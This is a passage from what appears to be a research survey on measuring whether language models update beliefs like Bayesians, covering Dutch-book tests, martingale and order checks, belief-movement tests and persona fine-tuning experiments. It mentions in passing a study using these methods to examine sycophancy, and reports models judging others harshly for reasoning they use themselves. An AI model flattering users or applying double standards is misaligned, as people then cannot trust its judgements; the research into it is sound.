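Noise in the likelihoods might explain part of this. A long remark has many tokens, and small differences in how probable each token is after "Austen" or "Wilde" add up to an expected update that partly reflects wording. Random errors in the expected updates lower the slope, which would fit Imran and colleagues' finding that the slope was lowest for the least probable evidence. But such errors also weaken the correlation. If a model updated in full and the errors were independent, the squared correlation could not exceed the slope. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the squared correlation is 0.55 and the slope is 0.46, so the model does seem to under-update. Dividing the slope by the squared correlation gives an upper limit of 84 percent on the share of the evidence it uses. For the larger models in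 the five families, these limits range from 74 to 93 percent.

Imran and colleagues also tried averaging the squared difference between expected and observed updates, but this score has a worse flaw. If a model gave every token the same probability, its expected and observed updates would both be zero, and it would get a perfect score. Imran and colleagues suspect that Fluri and colleagues (2023) found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because they used an error-based measure.

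*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the coefficient in games, where the hidden fact may be an opponent's type of strategy. In early rounds, a model's internal beliefs updated in a much more Bayesian way than its stated beliefs. A low coefficient for stated beliefs may therefore come from how the model reports its beliefs rather than how it updates them.

### Asking for all the numbers

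If token probabilities aren't available, the experimenter can ask the model to state its prior, likelihoods and posterior. *BASIL* (2025) does this to study sycophancy. It calculates $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence, from the stated prior and likelihoods. If the model stated $P(E)$ separately, its answers could imply a posterior above 1. For example, a prior of 0.6, a likelihood of 0.9 and a $P(E)$ of 0.5 would imply a posterior of 1.08.

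A model's answers can be more consistent when it sees its earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests this with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of two personas, Tovin and Marrel, is the source, and a model gives Tovin 0.6 in one chat and Marrel 0.5 in another. If it buys a ticket on each persona at those prices, and the ticket naming the source returns 1, it pays 1.10 and gets back 1. The tests used 30 sets of forecasting questions to check three rules: probabilities add up to 1, a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event get the same probability. Across separate chats, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one chat, this fell to 10 percent of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set for Gemma 4 31B.

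A measured inconsistency may therefore come from using separate chats rather than from how the model updates. Putting every question in one chat can instead make the model look misleadingly consistent, because it can calculate its posterior from the numbers it has just written.

The hospital experiment by Vitali and Banaji shows that the order of the questions can affect consistency. Each model completed 420 sessions, each a single conversation in which it gave the likelihoods either before or after its prior and posterior. The median prior for the man being the doctor was about 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.73 for GPT-4o. Both models nearly always gave a likelihood of zero for a nurse performing surgery, which implies a posterior of 1. Claude matched this when it stated the likelihoods first, but its median posterior was 0.95 when it stated them last. GPT-4o's answers also depended heavily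 on the order. Neither model was far from its own Bayesian answer, but agreement was best when the model had already stated the zero likelihood.

The "hypocrisy" in the paper's title refers to a second experiment, with 840 sessions per model. The models first solved a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about "Person X", who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. The models then rated this judgement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. Human participants in an earlier study gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales, and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models condemn others for reasoning they use themselves.

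The low accuracy ratings may be consistent with the models' own beliefs. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong to think either more likely to be one. The human participants thought that some nurses do perform surgery, so their prior should still have affected their accuracy ratings. The charge of hypocrisy applies better to the models' fairness ratings, because the models also gave the man a higher probability of being the doctor before any surgery was mentioned.

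### The martingale property

Another check needs no likelihoods. A Bayesian can expect to change its mind but can't expect to change it in a particular direction, because it should already have moved that way. The average of its possible next posteriors, weighted by how probable it thinks each one, equals its current posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(H \mid D, x_{\text{next}}) \mid D\big] = P(H \mid D)$$

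Probabilities that behave like this form a *martingale*. Take the original version of the number task, where persona A picks from 1 to 6 and persona B from 1 to 4. From even odds, the chance of a low number is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔, or 5/6. A low number raises B's posterior to 0.60, and a 5 or 6 lowers it to 0:

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.60 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0 = 0.50$$

The weights have to come from the observer's own predictions. If B is the source, every number is low and the posterior rises every time, but this is not an inconsistency. The experimenter must either choose the persona at random for each run, using the probabilities given to the model, or let the model generate the data.

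The property is also a weak test of how much a model updates. The table applies four rules to one draw in the softened version, starting from even odds:

| Rule | Tovin after a low number | Tovin after a high number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct update | 0.574 | 0.231 | 0.500 |
| Twice the correct update | 0.646 | 0.083 | 0.524 |
| Half the correct update | 0.537 | 0.354 | 0.498 |
| No update | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

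A model that ignores all evidence passes perfectly, and one that uses half of it would need an enormous number of runs to fail.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the property into tests of in-context learning by letting the model continue a sequence. If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same data is equally probable, a Bayesian's forecast for the next item must equal its forecast for any later one:

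$$P(x_{n+1} = x \mid D) = P(x_{n+k} = x \mid D)$$

With even odds on Tovin and Marrel, the next number is low with probability 0.783. This probability rises to 0.801 after a low number and falls to 0.721 after a high one. Weighted by the chances of a low and a high number, these average to 0.783, so the forecast for the second number matches the forecast for the first. If the average changed, the model would be learning from data it had generated itself, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

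Two of their checks follow from this property. The average of the generated values should stay level along the sequence, and each value should be as strongly related to distant later values as to nearby ones. The third check is whether the model's uncertainty about the source shrinks with more data as fast as a Bayesian's does. They ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model to see how much variation to expect by chance. They tested language models ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, all now old.

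After 50 coin flips, most models passed the first two checks when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With draws from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. On the third check, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

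The results rule out exact Bayesian prediction in these models. They are weaker evidence about how the models respond to data that someone else produced, because the test also requires a model to sample well. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models sample badly, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a reason for the poor results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Small errors also accumulate over a long sequence. If a model has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each flip, 22 percent of 25-flip sequences and 63 percent of 100-flip sequences will contain at least one error.

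### Replies and later scores

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and measure how much worse the models' predictions are than a Bayesian predictor's, in extra bits of surprisal per prediction. After 256 draws, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.020 bits on coin flips and 0.039 bits on a source with four symbols. The gap for the 14B model was about half as large.

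These gaps are tiny, but Chlon and colleagues recognise that by 256 draws almost any sensible predictor agrees with the Bayesian one. They also compared the models with a predictor that uses the frequencies so far. After four draws from the four-symbol source, Qwen2.5-7B was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the frequency predictor. Much of this difference arises because the frequency predictor treats a symbol that hasn't appeared yet as almost impossible. The difference nearly vanished when the frequency predictor added one to every count. Adding one is itself a Bayesian method with a different prior, so the comparison supports some form of Bayesian smoothing but doesn't show which.

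In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test from coin flips to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in view. In an example from Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift.

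A settled average is compatible with the martingale property but doesn't establish it, since a model that copied its earlier answers would settle too. The settled answers could also be less accurate than direct ones. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked directly and 50 percent when it answered repeatedly without starting from the independent answers.

The *Martingale Score*, from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applies the idea to written reasoning. A judge model reads the reasoning and assigns a probability to the belief expressed at each stage. The score $M$ is the slope when the change in belief is regressed on the earlier belief:

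$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{earlier}} = M\,b_{\text{earlier}} + c$$

For a Bayesian, $M$ should be 0. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. They tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about academic papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves about 0.05 further upwards in each step than one that starts at 0.3.

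Random errors by the judge can't easily explain the positive scores, because they push the slope down. If the judge reads the earlier belief too high, the next change looks too low. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the judge's errors have one of 0.10, a perfect Bayesian would score −0.20. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of AI agents, corrects for this by using an earlier reading of the belief, which has a separate error, to estimate the slope. Systematic errors are harder to exclude. If models hedge when they start reasoning and write more firmly at the end, the judge's readings could suggest entrenchment when only the tone had changed.

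The same study of agents also compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the sum of the squared changes in belief equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty. A belief that repeatedly swings between 0.3 and 0.7 moves a lot without reducing uncertainty, and a model that does this in most runs is overreacting.

### The order of the evidence

A Bayesian's final posterior doesn't depend on the order of independent evidence. Testing this requires only the model's answers to the same evidence in different orders, and any difference between them sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose a model assigns an author a probability of 0.90 after reading four passages in one order and 0.70 after reading them in another. Whatever the correct posterior is, at least one answer is wrong by 0.10 or more, half the difference between them.

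Igoe and colleagues measured how much extra weight models gave to whatever came first. They put the same experimental result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and filled the other places with neutral text in a fixed order. The bias appeared in four models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite bias on arithmetic problems, where every model gave too much weight to the most recent messages. There seems to be no general rule for correcting order effects, so each task needs its own test.

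The size of the effect also varies. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 exam questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 orders. The probability it assigned to the right answer varied little across the orders, with an average standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. On factual questions with several passages of evidence, averaging the predictions over different orders improved Qwen's score by 0.104 nats per token but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 0.010.

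Part of the cause is how a transformer encodes each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers for every example in a prompt, the variance due to the examples' order fell by a factor of about 21 on a Bayesian prediction task. The same change made the model's predictions much worse on a task where the first example had a special role, because the model needed the positions for that task.

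A good test of order should therefore include a task in which order matters, since a model that couldn't detect order would otherwise get a perfect score. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) has such a control. It measures how much a model's predictions vary over 50 random orders of the earlier trials. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly varied on a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects, but they did vary, as they should, on a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

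It also helps to run the same evidence through a method known to be consistent. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) used a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for estimating an unknown curve from a few points. The Gaussian process reached the same final state whatever the order of the evidence, while the language model could reach different ones.

### Consistent but wrong beliefs

Consistency is necessary for Bayesian updating, but a consistent model can still have inaccurate beliefs. Suppose a model confuses the two number personas and thinks that Tovin rolls the fair die, but otherwise updates correctly from even odds. After ten low numbers, it assigns Tovin a probability of 0.05, when the correct answer is 0.95. It still passes every consistency test, because its coherence coefficient and slope are both 1, its beliefs form a martingale under its own predictions, and the order of the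 numbers makes no difference. A model that updated correctly from a wrong prior would also pass these tests.

In practice, consistency and accuracy may still go together. He and colleagues found that forecasts were less accurate in the setups where the Martingale Score was further from 0. At a score of 0.04, the forecasts were less accurate than answering 50 percent to every question. They found no such link for decisions about academic papers, which they attribute to noise in real acceptance decisions. Kim and colleagues found that reducing the drift didn't always improve calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

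Calibration is also the most useful external check for natural personas, because it requires knowing only who wrote each text. The experimenter can draw texts by the chemist and the satirist at known rates, tell the model those rates and record its probability for each author. The chemist should have written about 70 percent of the texts for which the model gives the chemist a probability of 0.70. A model that always answered with the base rate would also pass, so the experimenter should check that the model tends to give the chemist a higher probability for the chemist's texts than for the satirist's.

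## Interpreting spikes and reversals

The probability a model gives to a persona sometimes jumps as evidence comes in and then falls back. A perfect Bayesian also produces such spikes in single runs, and with three or more hypotheses it can produce them even in the average of many runs, so a spike alone does not show that the model failed to update properly.

### Spikes in a single run

In the original version of the number task, persona A picks from 1 to 6 and persona B from 1 to 4. When A is the source, its first three numbers are all 4 or lower in 30 percent of runs. A perfect Bayesian who started from even odds would then give B, the wrong persona, a probability of 0.77. That probability falls to 0 when the first 5 or 6 appears. Plotted on its own, the run looks as if the model jumped to a conclusion and had to take it back, although every update was correct.

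*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this can happen. If the data come from the true persona, the odds of a given rival against it reach $k$ times their starting value, at any point in the run, in at most $1/k$ of runs. Write $L_n$ for the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true persona after $n$ numbers. Then

$$P(L_n \ge k \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{k}$$

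The proof uses the fact that $L_n$ has an average of 1 at every $n$ when the true persona produces the data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves this for posterior odds against a true model. If we stop each run when $L_n$ first reaches $k$, the average at the stopping point still can't exceed 1. Each stopped run has a value of at least $k$, so at most $1/k$ of the runs can have stopped. Ramdas gives a similar argument in *Proof of Ville's inequality*. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains the result in terms of gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

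The limit covers the whole run, so the experimenter can look at the model's answer after every number without choosing a stopping point in advance.

The number task comes very close to the limit. Seeing $n$ low numbers in a row multiplies the odds for B by $1.5^n$, and A produces such a sequence with probability $(2/3)^n$, which equals $1/1.5^n$. When $k$ falls between two powers of 1.5, the odds overshoot it. A tenfold rise, for example, takes six low numbers, which multiply the odds by 11.4, so it happens in 8.8 percent of runs, below the limit of 10 percent. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024) explains that the inequality is exact only when nothing overshoots. In the softened version of the task, the wrong persona's odds rise tenfold in about 9 percent of runs.

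The experimenter can use this limit as a check. If a model doubles every update, each low number multiplies its odds for B by 2.25, so three low numbers are enough for a tenfold rise. That happens in 30 percent of runs, three times the limit. A model that updates too little passes easily, so the check detects only overreaction.

The limit applies to each rival separately. With five rivals, each could rise tenfold in a tenth of runs, so up to half of all runs could contain a tenfold rise for at least one of them. An experimenter who notices a spike and then asks how surprising it is has to count every persona that might have spiked.

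### What averaging removes

Averaging over runs removes these spikes. With A as the source, B's probability after $n$ numbers is $1.5^n/(1+1.5^n)$ if all of them were low, and 0 otherwise. The average over all runs is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1.5^n} \times \frac{1.5^n}{1+1.5^n} = \frac{1}{1+1.5^n}$$

which only falls as $n$ grows.

| Numbers seen | Runs with no 5 or 6 yet | Probability of B in those runs | Average probability of B over all runs |
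|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The values in the third column rise because the column leaves out runs in which a high number has already appeared. An experimenter who dropped those runs as uninteresting would see growing confidence in the wrong persona.

More generally, the true persona's average probability can't fall, provided that the data really come from that persona and the observer has the right likelihoods. Let $O$ be the odds against the true persona, meaning the probability of all its rivals together divided by its own. If the true persona produces the next number $x$ with probability $f(x)$, and the rivals produce it with average probability $r(x)$, then $x$ multiplies $O$ by $r(x)/f(x)$. Averaging over the numbers the true persona can produce gives

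$$\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{new}}] = \sum_x f(x)\, O\, \frac{r(x)}{f(x)} = O \sum_x r(x) \le O$$

So the odds against the truth stay level or fall on average. The true persona's probability is $p = 1/(1+O)$, a curve that bends upwards, and for any such curve the average of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality):

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{new}}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{1+O_{\text{new}}}\right] \ge \frac{1}{1+\mathbb{E}[O_{\text{new}}]} \ge \frac{1}{1+O} = p$$

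One draw from A, starting from even odds, shows both steps. Two times in three, the odds against A rise to 1.5 and A's probability falls to 0.40. Otherwise, the odds against A fall to 0 and A's probability rises to 1. On average, the odds against A stay at 1, while A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

The proof holds for any prior that gives the true persona some probability, so a model with a terrible prior should still pass. This test fixes the source, whereas the martingale property averages over sources drawn according to the prior and predicts no average change. If a true persona's average probability falls by more than sampling error can explain, the model either has the wrong likelihoods or isn't following Bayes' rule. Asking the model what each persona would produce helps to tell which.

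With only two personas, the wrong one's average must fall or stay level, since the two probabilities add up to 1.

### A rival that rises and falls on average

With three hypotheses, the probability of a wrong persona can rise and then fall in every run, and therefore in the average too. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.98 that the text comes from an ordinary assistant, and 0.01 for each of two unusual personas, A and B. Each batch of data is 100 times as probable under A as under the assistant, and 50 times as probable under B as under the assistant.

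| Batches seen | Assistant | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 3 | below 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The probability of B rises twentyfold, levels off and then declines, although each batch carries the same evidence. A hypothesis gains probability when it predicts the data better than the weighted average of all the hypotheses. At first the assistant hypothesis has nearly all the weight, and B gains because it predicts the data much better than the assistant does. By the third batch, nearly all the weight has moved to A, which predicts the data better than B, so B no longer gains.

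The hump disappears if we compare the hypotheses two at a time. With every batch, the odds of B against the assistant rise fiftyfold and the odds of B against A halve, so both plot as straight lines in log odds. An experimenter who sees a persona rise and fall should therefore plot its log odds against each rival separately. If those lines are steady, the hump is no evidence against Bayesian updating. If a line changes direction while the evidence keeps favoring the same hypothesis, Bayesian updating alone doesn't explain the result.

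A similar pattern, called *early ascent*, occurs in ordinary in-context learning, where a model's error first rises and then falls as the prompt gets more examples. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) cites GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. GPT-3 was right 76.2 percent of the time with no examples, 72.5 percent with one and 86.4 percent with several.

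Xie and colleagues saw the same dip in their synthetic data and attributed it to the unnatural structure of a prompt made of examples, which distracts the model at first. Lin and Lee propose that a few examples can make a model retrieve the wrong skill. In one of their prompts, the question "What is the color of apple?" is followed by its Korean translation and then by "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 should have translated the second question, but instead answered in Korean that bananas are yellow.

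Their mathematical version assumes that pre-training tasks fall into clusters, and that the model performs exact Bayesian inference over them. New examples change the weight of each cluster and shift its centre towards the task in the prompt. If the clusters are tight, the weights change first. When the inputs in the prompt resemble those of a wrong cluster, that cluster gains weight and the error rises until there are enough examples to shift the centres. In one of their simulations, the wrong cluster kept gaining weight until the prompt held 32 examples. They also prove that this initial rise in error, called early ascent, must occur if the clusters are tight enough and relying entirely on the most misleading task would be worse than having no examples.

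This doesn't contradict the proof about the true persona. The task in the prompt may combine inputs typical of one cluster with answers typical of another, so it need not be a likely draw from any cluster. Prediction error also differs from the probability of the true hypothesis. A blend that spreads its weight across several hypotheses can predict better than one that leans towards a single wrong hypothesis.

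Lin and Lee's test of GPT-4 looks very much like the three-hypothesis table. They gave it examples of "biased addition", whose answers differ systematically from the true sums, and measured its error rate against both rules. The table turns those error rates into the share of answers that fit each rule:

| Examples | Ordinary addition (%) | Biased addition (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 | 75.0 |
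| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |

Ordinary addition corresponds to B. It first gains probability at the expense of everything else GPT-4 might have done with the numbers, then loses it to the rule that generated the examples, which rises throughout. The early gain is awkward for the Bayesian reading because the examples contradict ordinary addition, so it should gain only if the model allows for mistakes in the prompt. Lin and Lee's theory assumes noisy answers in pre-training, and a model trained on a lot of human text should expect some. But nobody measured how much error GPT-4 expects, so the table fits the Bayesian account without testing the size of the updates.

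### How much movement is too much

Some models may swing back and forth without ever settling. The study of AI agents compares movement with uncertainty, based on a test from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019). *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability $p$, and *uncertainty* is $p(1-p)$, which is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.

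The proof that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty takes one line of algebra. For a single step from $p$ to $p'$,

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\big] = (2p-1)(p-p')$$

By the martingale property, the average of $p'$ is $p$, so the right-hand side averages to zero. For both to hold, the experimenter has to draw the source for each run at random, using the stated priors.

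On the first draw in the original number task, B goes from 0.50 to 0.60 with probability 5/6 and to 0 with probability 1/6. The expected movement is 5/6 × 0.01 + 1/6 × 0.25, or 0.05. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and averages 5/6 × 0.24, or 0.20, after the draw, so its expected fall is also 0.05.

This example only illustrates the equality. As Augenblick and Rabin note, a first draw from even odds passes whatever the model does, because the factor $2p-1$ is zero at $p = 0.5$. A real test needs later draws, where a model could violate the equality. From 0.60, for example, the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty on the next draw should both be 0.055.

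The original version is still a poor choice, because a 5 or a 6 takes B to 0 however strongly the model usually updates. From 0.60, a model that doubled its updates would have an expected movement of 0.073 and an expected fall in uncertainty of 0.087, so it would seem to move too little. The softened version, where Tovin is the narrow persona and no number rules anyone out, gives the right signs. The table shows one more draw after five low numbers, when Tovin is at 0.82:

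| Rule for the next update | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 1.00 |
| Twice the correct size | 0.0447 | 0.0366 | 1.22 |
| Half the correct size | 0.0020 | 0.0039 | 0.51 |

The ratio is easy to compare across experiments. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 percent more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. The test can also reject Bayesian updating in a single run if the probabilities swing enough. In a run that starts from even odds and ends with the answer revealed, a Bayesian's total movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5 percent of the time. Seventeen swings between 0.3 and 0.7 would exceed that threshold. The bound is conservative, and their simulations suggest that the real cutoff is closer to 1.31.

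The test requires no knowledge of the generators, as *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) also stresses, so it suits personas that write ordinary prose. Like the other consistency checks, it can't detect when the model is wrong about what each persona writes.

Noise in the readout is the main danger, because random errors can make a belief appear to move when it doesn't. Independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$ add $2\sigma^2$ to the movement at each step and leave the average fall in uncertainty almost unchanged. Suppose the experimenter estimates Tovin's probability from 100 answers at each step. When the probability is near 0.82, the errors add about 0.003 to a true movement of 0.0099. A perfect Bayesian then gets a ratio of about 1.3, which is higher than the 1.22 for a model that doubles its updates.

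*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* corrects for noise in belief readings. If a reading is too high by chance, the belief seems to jump up and then drop back, so noise makes each change tend to reverse the one before. The paper estimates the noise from the size of this tendency and subtracts it. On a simulated perfect Bayesian with noisy readings, the average excess movement was 0.024 before the correction and about zero after it. The paper then applies the correction to five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing which laboratory experiments to run next. All five models' beliefs still moved too much on every dataset analysed, and the first batch of results moved them about three times as far as later batches.

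This correction can remove real spikes because it assumes that genuine changes in belief don't tend to reverse each other. That is true of a Bayesian but may not be true of the model being tested. If the model overreacts to each item and then corrects itself, the method will count much of that as noise. Asking the model the same question again, with the same data in the prompt, measures the noise directly. Any tendency for successive changes to reverse each other beyond what this noise explains is then evidence against Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin say that the correlation between successive changes is probably a more powerful test than theirs for errors that the next step corrects.

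### Axolotl's rise and fall

In the fine-tuning experiment by Imran and colleagues, the curve for the name that GPT-4o gave itself has many spikes and reversals. The curve is based on 100 answers after each of the seven rounds of training towards Axolotl, the vowel-using chatbot.

After round 1, the model called itself Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, more often than before. In later rounds, its use of that name fell sharply, as did its use of Albatross, which answers only with a wrong "yes" or "no". Its use of Axolotl rose until round 2 and then declined, apart from a second spike at round 5. That rate was above its starting level in rounds 1 to 5 and below it in rounds 6 and 7, when the training answers were most like Axolotl's.

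Imran and colleagues count the early rise as evidence that the model inferred its persona, but they say it is unclear whether the later decline should count as evidence against this.

The answers came from a model told to use only vowel-initial words, not from Axolotl, so the proof that average belief in a true persona can't fall doesn't apply. By the rough calculation given earlier for this experiment, belief in Axolotl should have fallen at first and risen only in the last three rounds. The observed curve does roughly the opposite, so simply weighing Axolotl against an ordinary assistant can't explain it.

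A third hypothesis could explain the later decline. The true source was an assistant following an instruction about vowels. If the model considered that possibility, Axolotl, like B, would gain on the ordinary assistant at first and then lose to a better explanation. This accounts less well for the rise in rounds 1 and 2, when at most half the words began with a vowel, unless the answers were odd in some other way that the model associated with Axolotl. Answers written under a strange instruction may well be stilted, even when they fail to follow it.

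Shared evidence explains Pangolin's rise even less well. In the three-hypothesis example, B gains only if it predicts the data better than the assistant does, and a chatbot that always replies in German predicts English answers much worse. GPT-4o may not have fully connected the name Pangolin with answering in German. *Cross-context abduction* reports that only GPT-4o mini clearly tended to answer in German when told that it was Pangolin. For GPT-4o, English answers might then have been only weak evidence against Pangolin, but they still wouldn't have been evidence for it.

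The more likely cause of the changes after round 1 is the training itself. The answers in round 1 were roughly like an ordinary assistant's, so they contained almost nothing characteristic of Axolotl. But the format changed in round 1. The descriptions had come with a system message (a standing instruction before the conversation) calling the model a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, while the rounds used a system message containing only a space. Training without that reminder might make the model more likely to use any of the chatbots' names, and Pangolin was already a common answer. A round of ordinary answers in the same format, from a model given no instruction about vowels, would test this. If Pangolin also becomes more common there, the vowels did not cause the increase.

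Imran and colleagues consider two other explanations for the later rounds. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. This fits the decline in all three names, and the model's decreasing tendency to describe itself as using vowels even as it used more of them. To test it, the experimenter can ask the model about the chatbots in the third person after each round, for example "Which chatbot uses only words that begin with a vowel?" If those answers get worse at the same rate, the model has forgotten who Axolotl is, and we can learn little about inference from its failure to use the name.

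The other is *mode collapse*, in which training on a narrow kind of text narrows everything the model writes. A model that has learned to begin nearly every word with a vowel will have trouble writing "My name is". The habit could also favour some names over others, since Axolotl and Albatross begin with a vowel and Pangolin doesn't. Albatross fell anyway, so the habit can't be the main reason Axolotl did better than the others, though the comparison is imperfect because long answers also contradict the description of Albatross. A multiple-choice question would avoid the problem if the options were numbered, since the letter A is itself a vowel.

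Noise could explain the spike at round 5. With 100 answers per round and a rate near 50 percent, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of about 7 points. Seven changes between rounds for each of three names and two models make 42 changes, and about two should pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

That calculation covers only the noise in sampling answers. All 100 answers in a round came from one trained model, and a second training on the same data might have given a different curve. If trainings vary with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and single answers from one model vary with variance $\sigma_w^2$, then the average over $m$ trainings with $n$ answers each has a variance of

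$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}$$

Suppose the rate varies between trainings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and sampling 100 answers adds an error of 5 points. One training with 100 answers has a total error of 11.2 points. Increasing the number of answers to 10,000 reduces the error only to 10.0 points, but averaging ten trainings with 100 answers each reduces it to 3.5. In a study of how training changes a model, 100 answers from one model therefore count as one run.

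The curve is weak evidence for or against Bayesian reasoning. Forgetting or narrowed outputs probably caused much of the decline, and the change of format may have caused the early rise. Neither effect would mean the model was updating badly on evidence about Axolotl.

### Contrary evidence that first has the opposite effect

Berczi and colleagues found another kind of reversal, an early rise under contrary evidence. In the GPT-4.1 models saved after the first two passes of fine-tuning, four or eight answers typical of an ordinary assistant made the model identify with the notorious historical figure more often. The rate fell only after more such answers.

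A Bayesian who interpreted the content sensibly should not do this. A historical person would hardly ever say they were an AI with no physical form, so even one such answer is strong evidence for the assistant persona. Berczi and colleagues' explanation is that the model at first gave more weight to the question-and-answer format, which was familiar from fine-tuning, than to the content.

A small calculation shows that the explanation works within Bayes' rule. Suppose the format adds 2 nats to the log odds for the persona as soon as the model recognises it, and adds nothing more when it is repeated. Suppose also that the content of each answer subtracts 0.2 nats. If the model starts at 71 percent, which was the rate after the second pass, the result is:

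| Contrary answers | Change from format (nats) | Change from content (nats) | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | +2.0 | −0.8 | 0.89 |
| 8 | +2.0 | −1.6 | 0.79 |
| 16 | +2.0 | −3.2 | 0.42 |
| 32 | +2.0 | −6.4 | 0.03 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the shape that Berczi and colleagues describe. That shape depends on the assumption that format counts as evidence only once, while content counts with every answer. This is reasonable, since the second question in a list adds little information about the format. However, the example gives content very little weight. If each answer subtracted 2 nats, as its wording seems to justify, the rise would be gone by the second answer. So the format explanation also requires the model to underweight the content of the answers.

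In a sense, the model's association of this format with the figure is correct, because short questions about someone's life always came with the figure's answers in its fine-tuning data. But its likelihoods are wrong for a prompt that the experimenter intends as evidence of an ordinary assistant. This also explains how the assistant's probability can fall at first on text that an assistant might have written.

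The early rise didn't appear in the models saved after later passes, but that doesn't count against the explanation. By the fifth pass the rate was already 99 percent. A further 1.2 nats would have raised it only to 99.7 percent, a difference too small to detect with 100 answers.

Sampling error is a less likely explanation for this rise than for the spike at round 5, because the rise appeared with both four and eight answers and in two saved models. But both models came from the same fine-tuning, and each rate came from asking the same few questions repeatedly, so the four results are far from independent.

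An experimenter can test this by varying the format and the content separately. One version would keep the original format but use neutral questions and answers, and another would present the contrary statements in a different form, such as a paragraph in which the assistant describes itself. If Berczi and colleagues are right, the neutral version should raise the persona's probability and keep it up, and the paragraph should lower it from the first sentence. If the paragraph also produces an early rise, the format isn't the cause. Mentioning glasses or photographs might instead raise the persona's probability, whatever the text says about them.

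### Telling the causes apart

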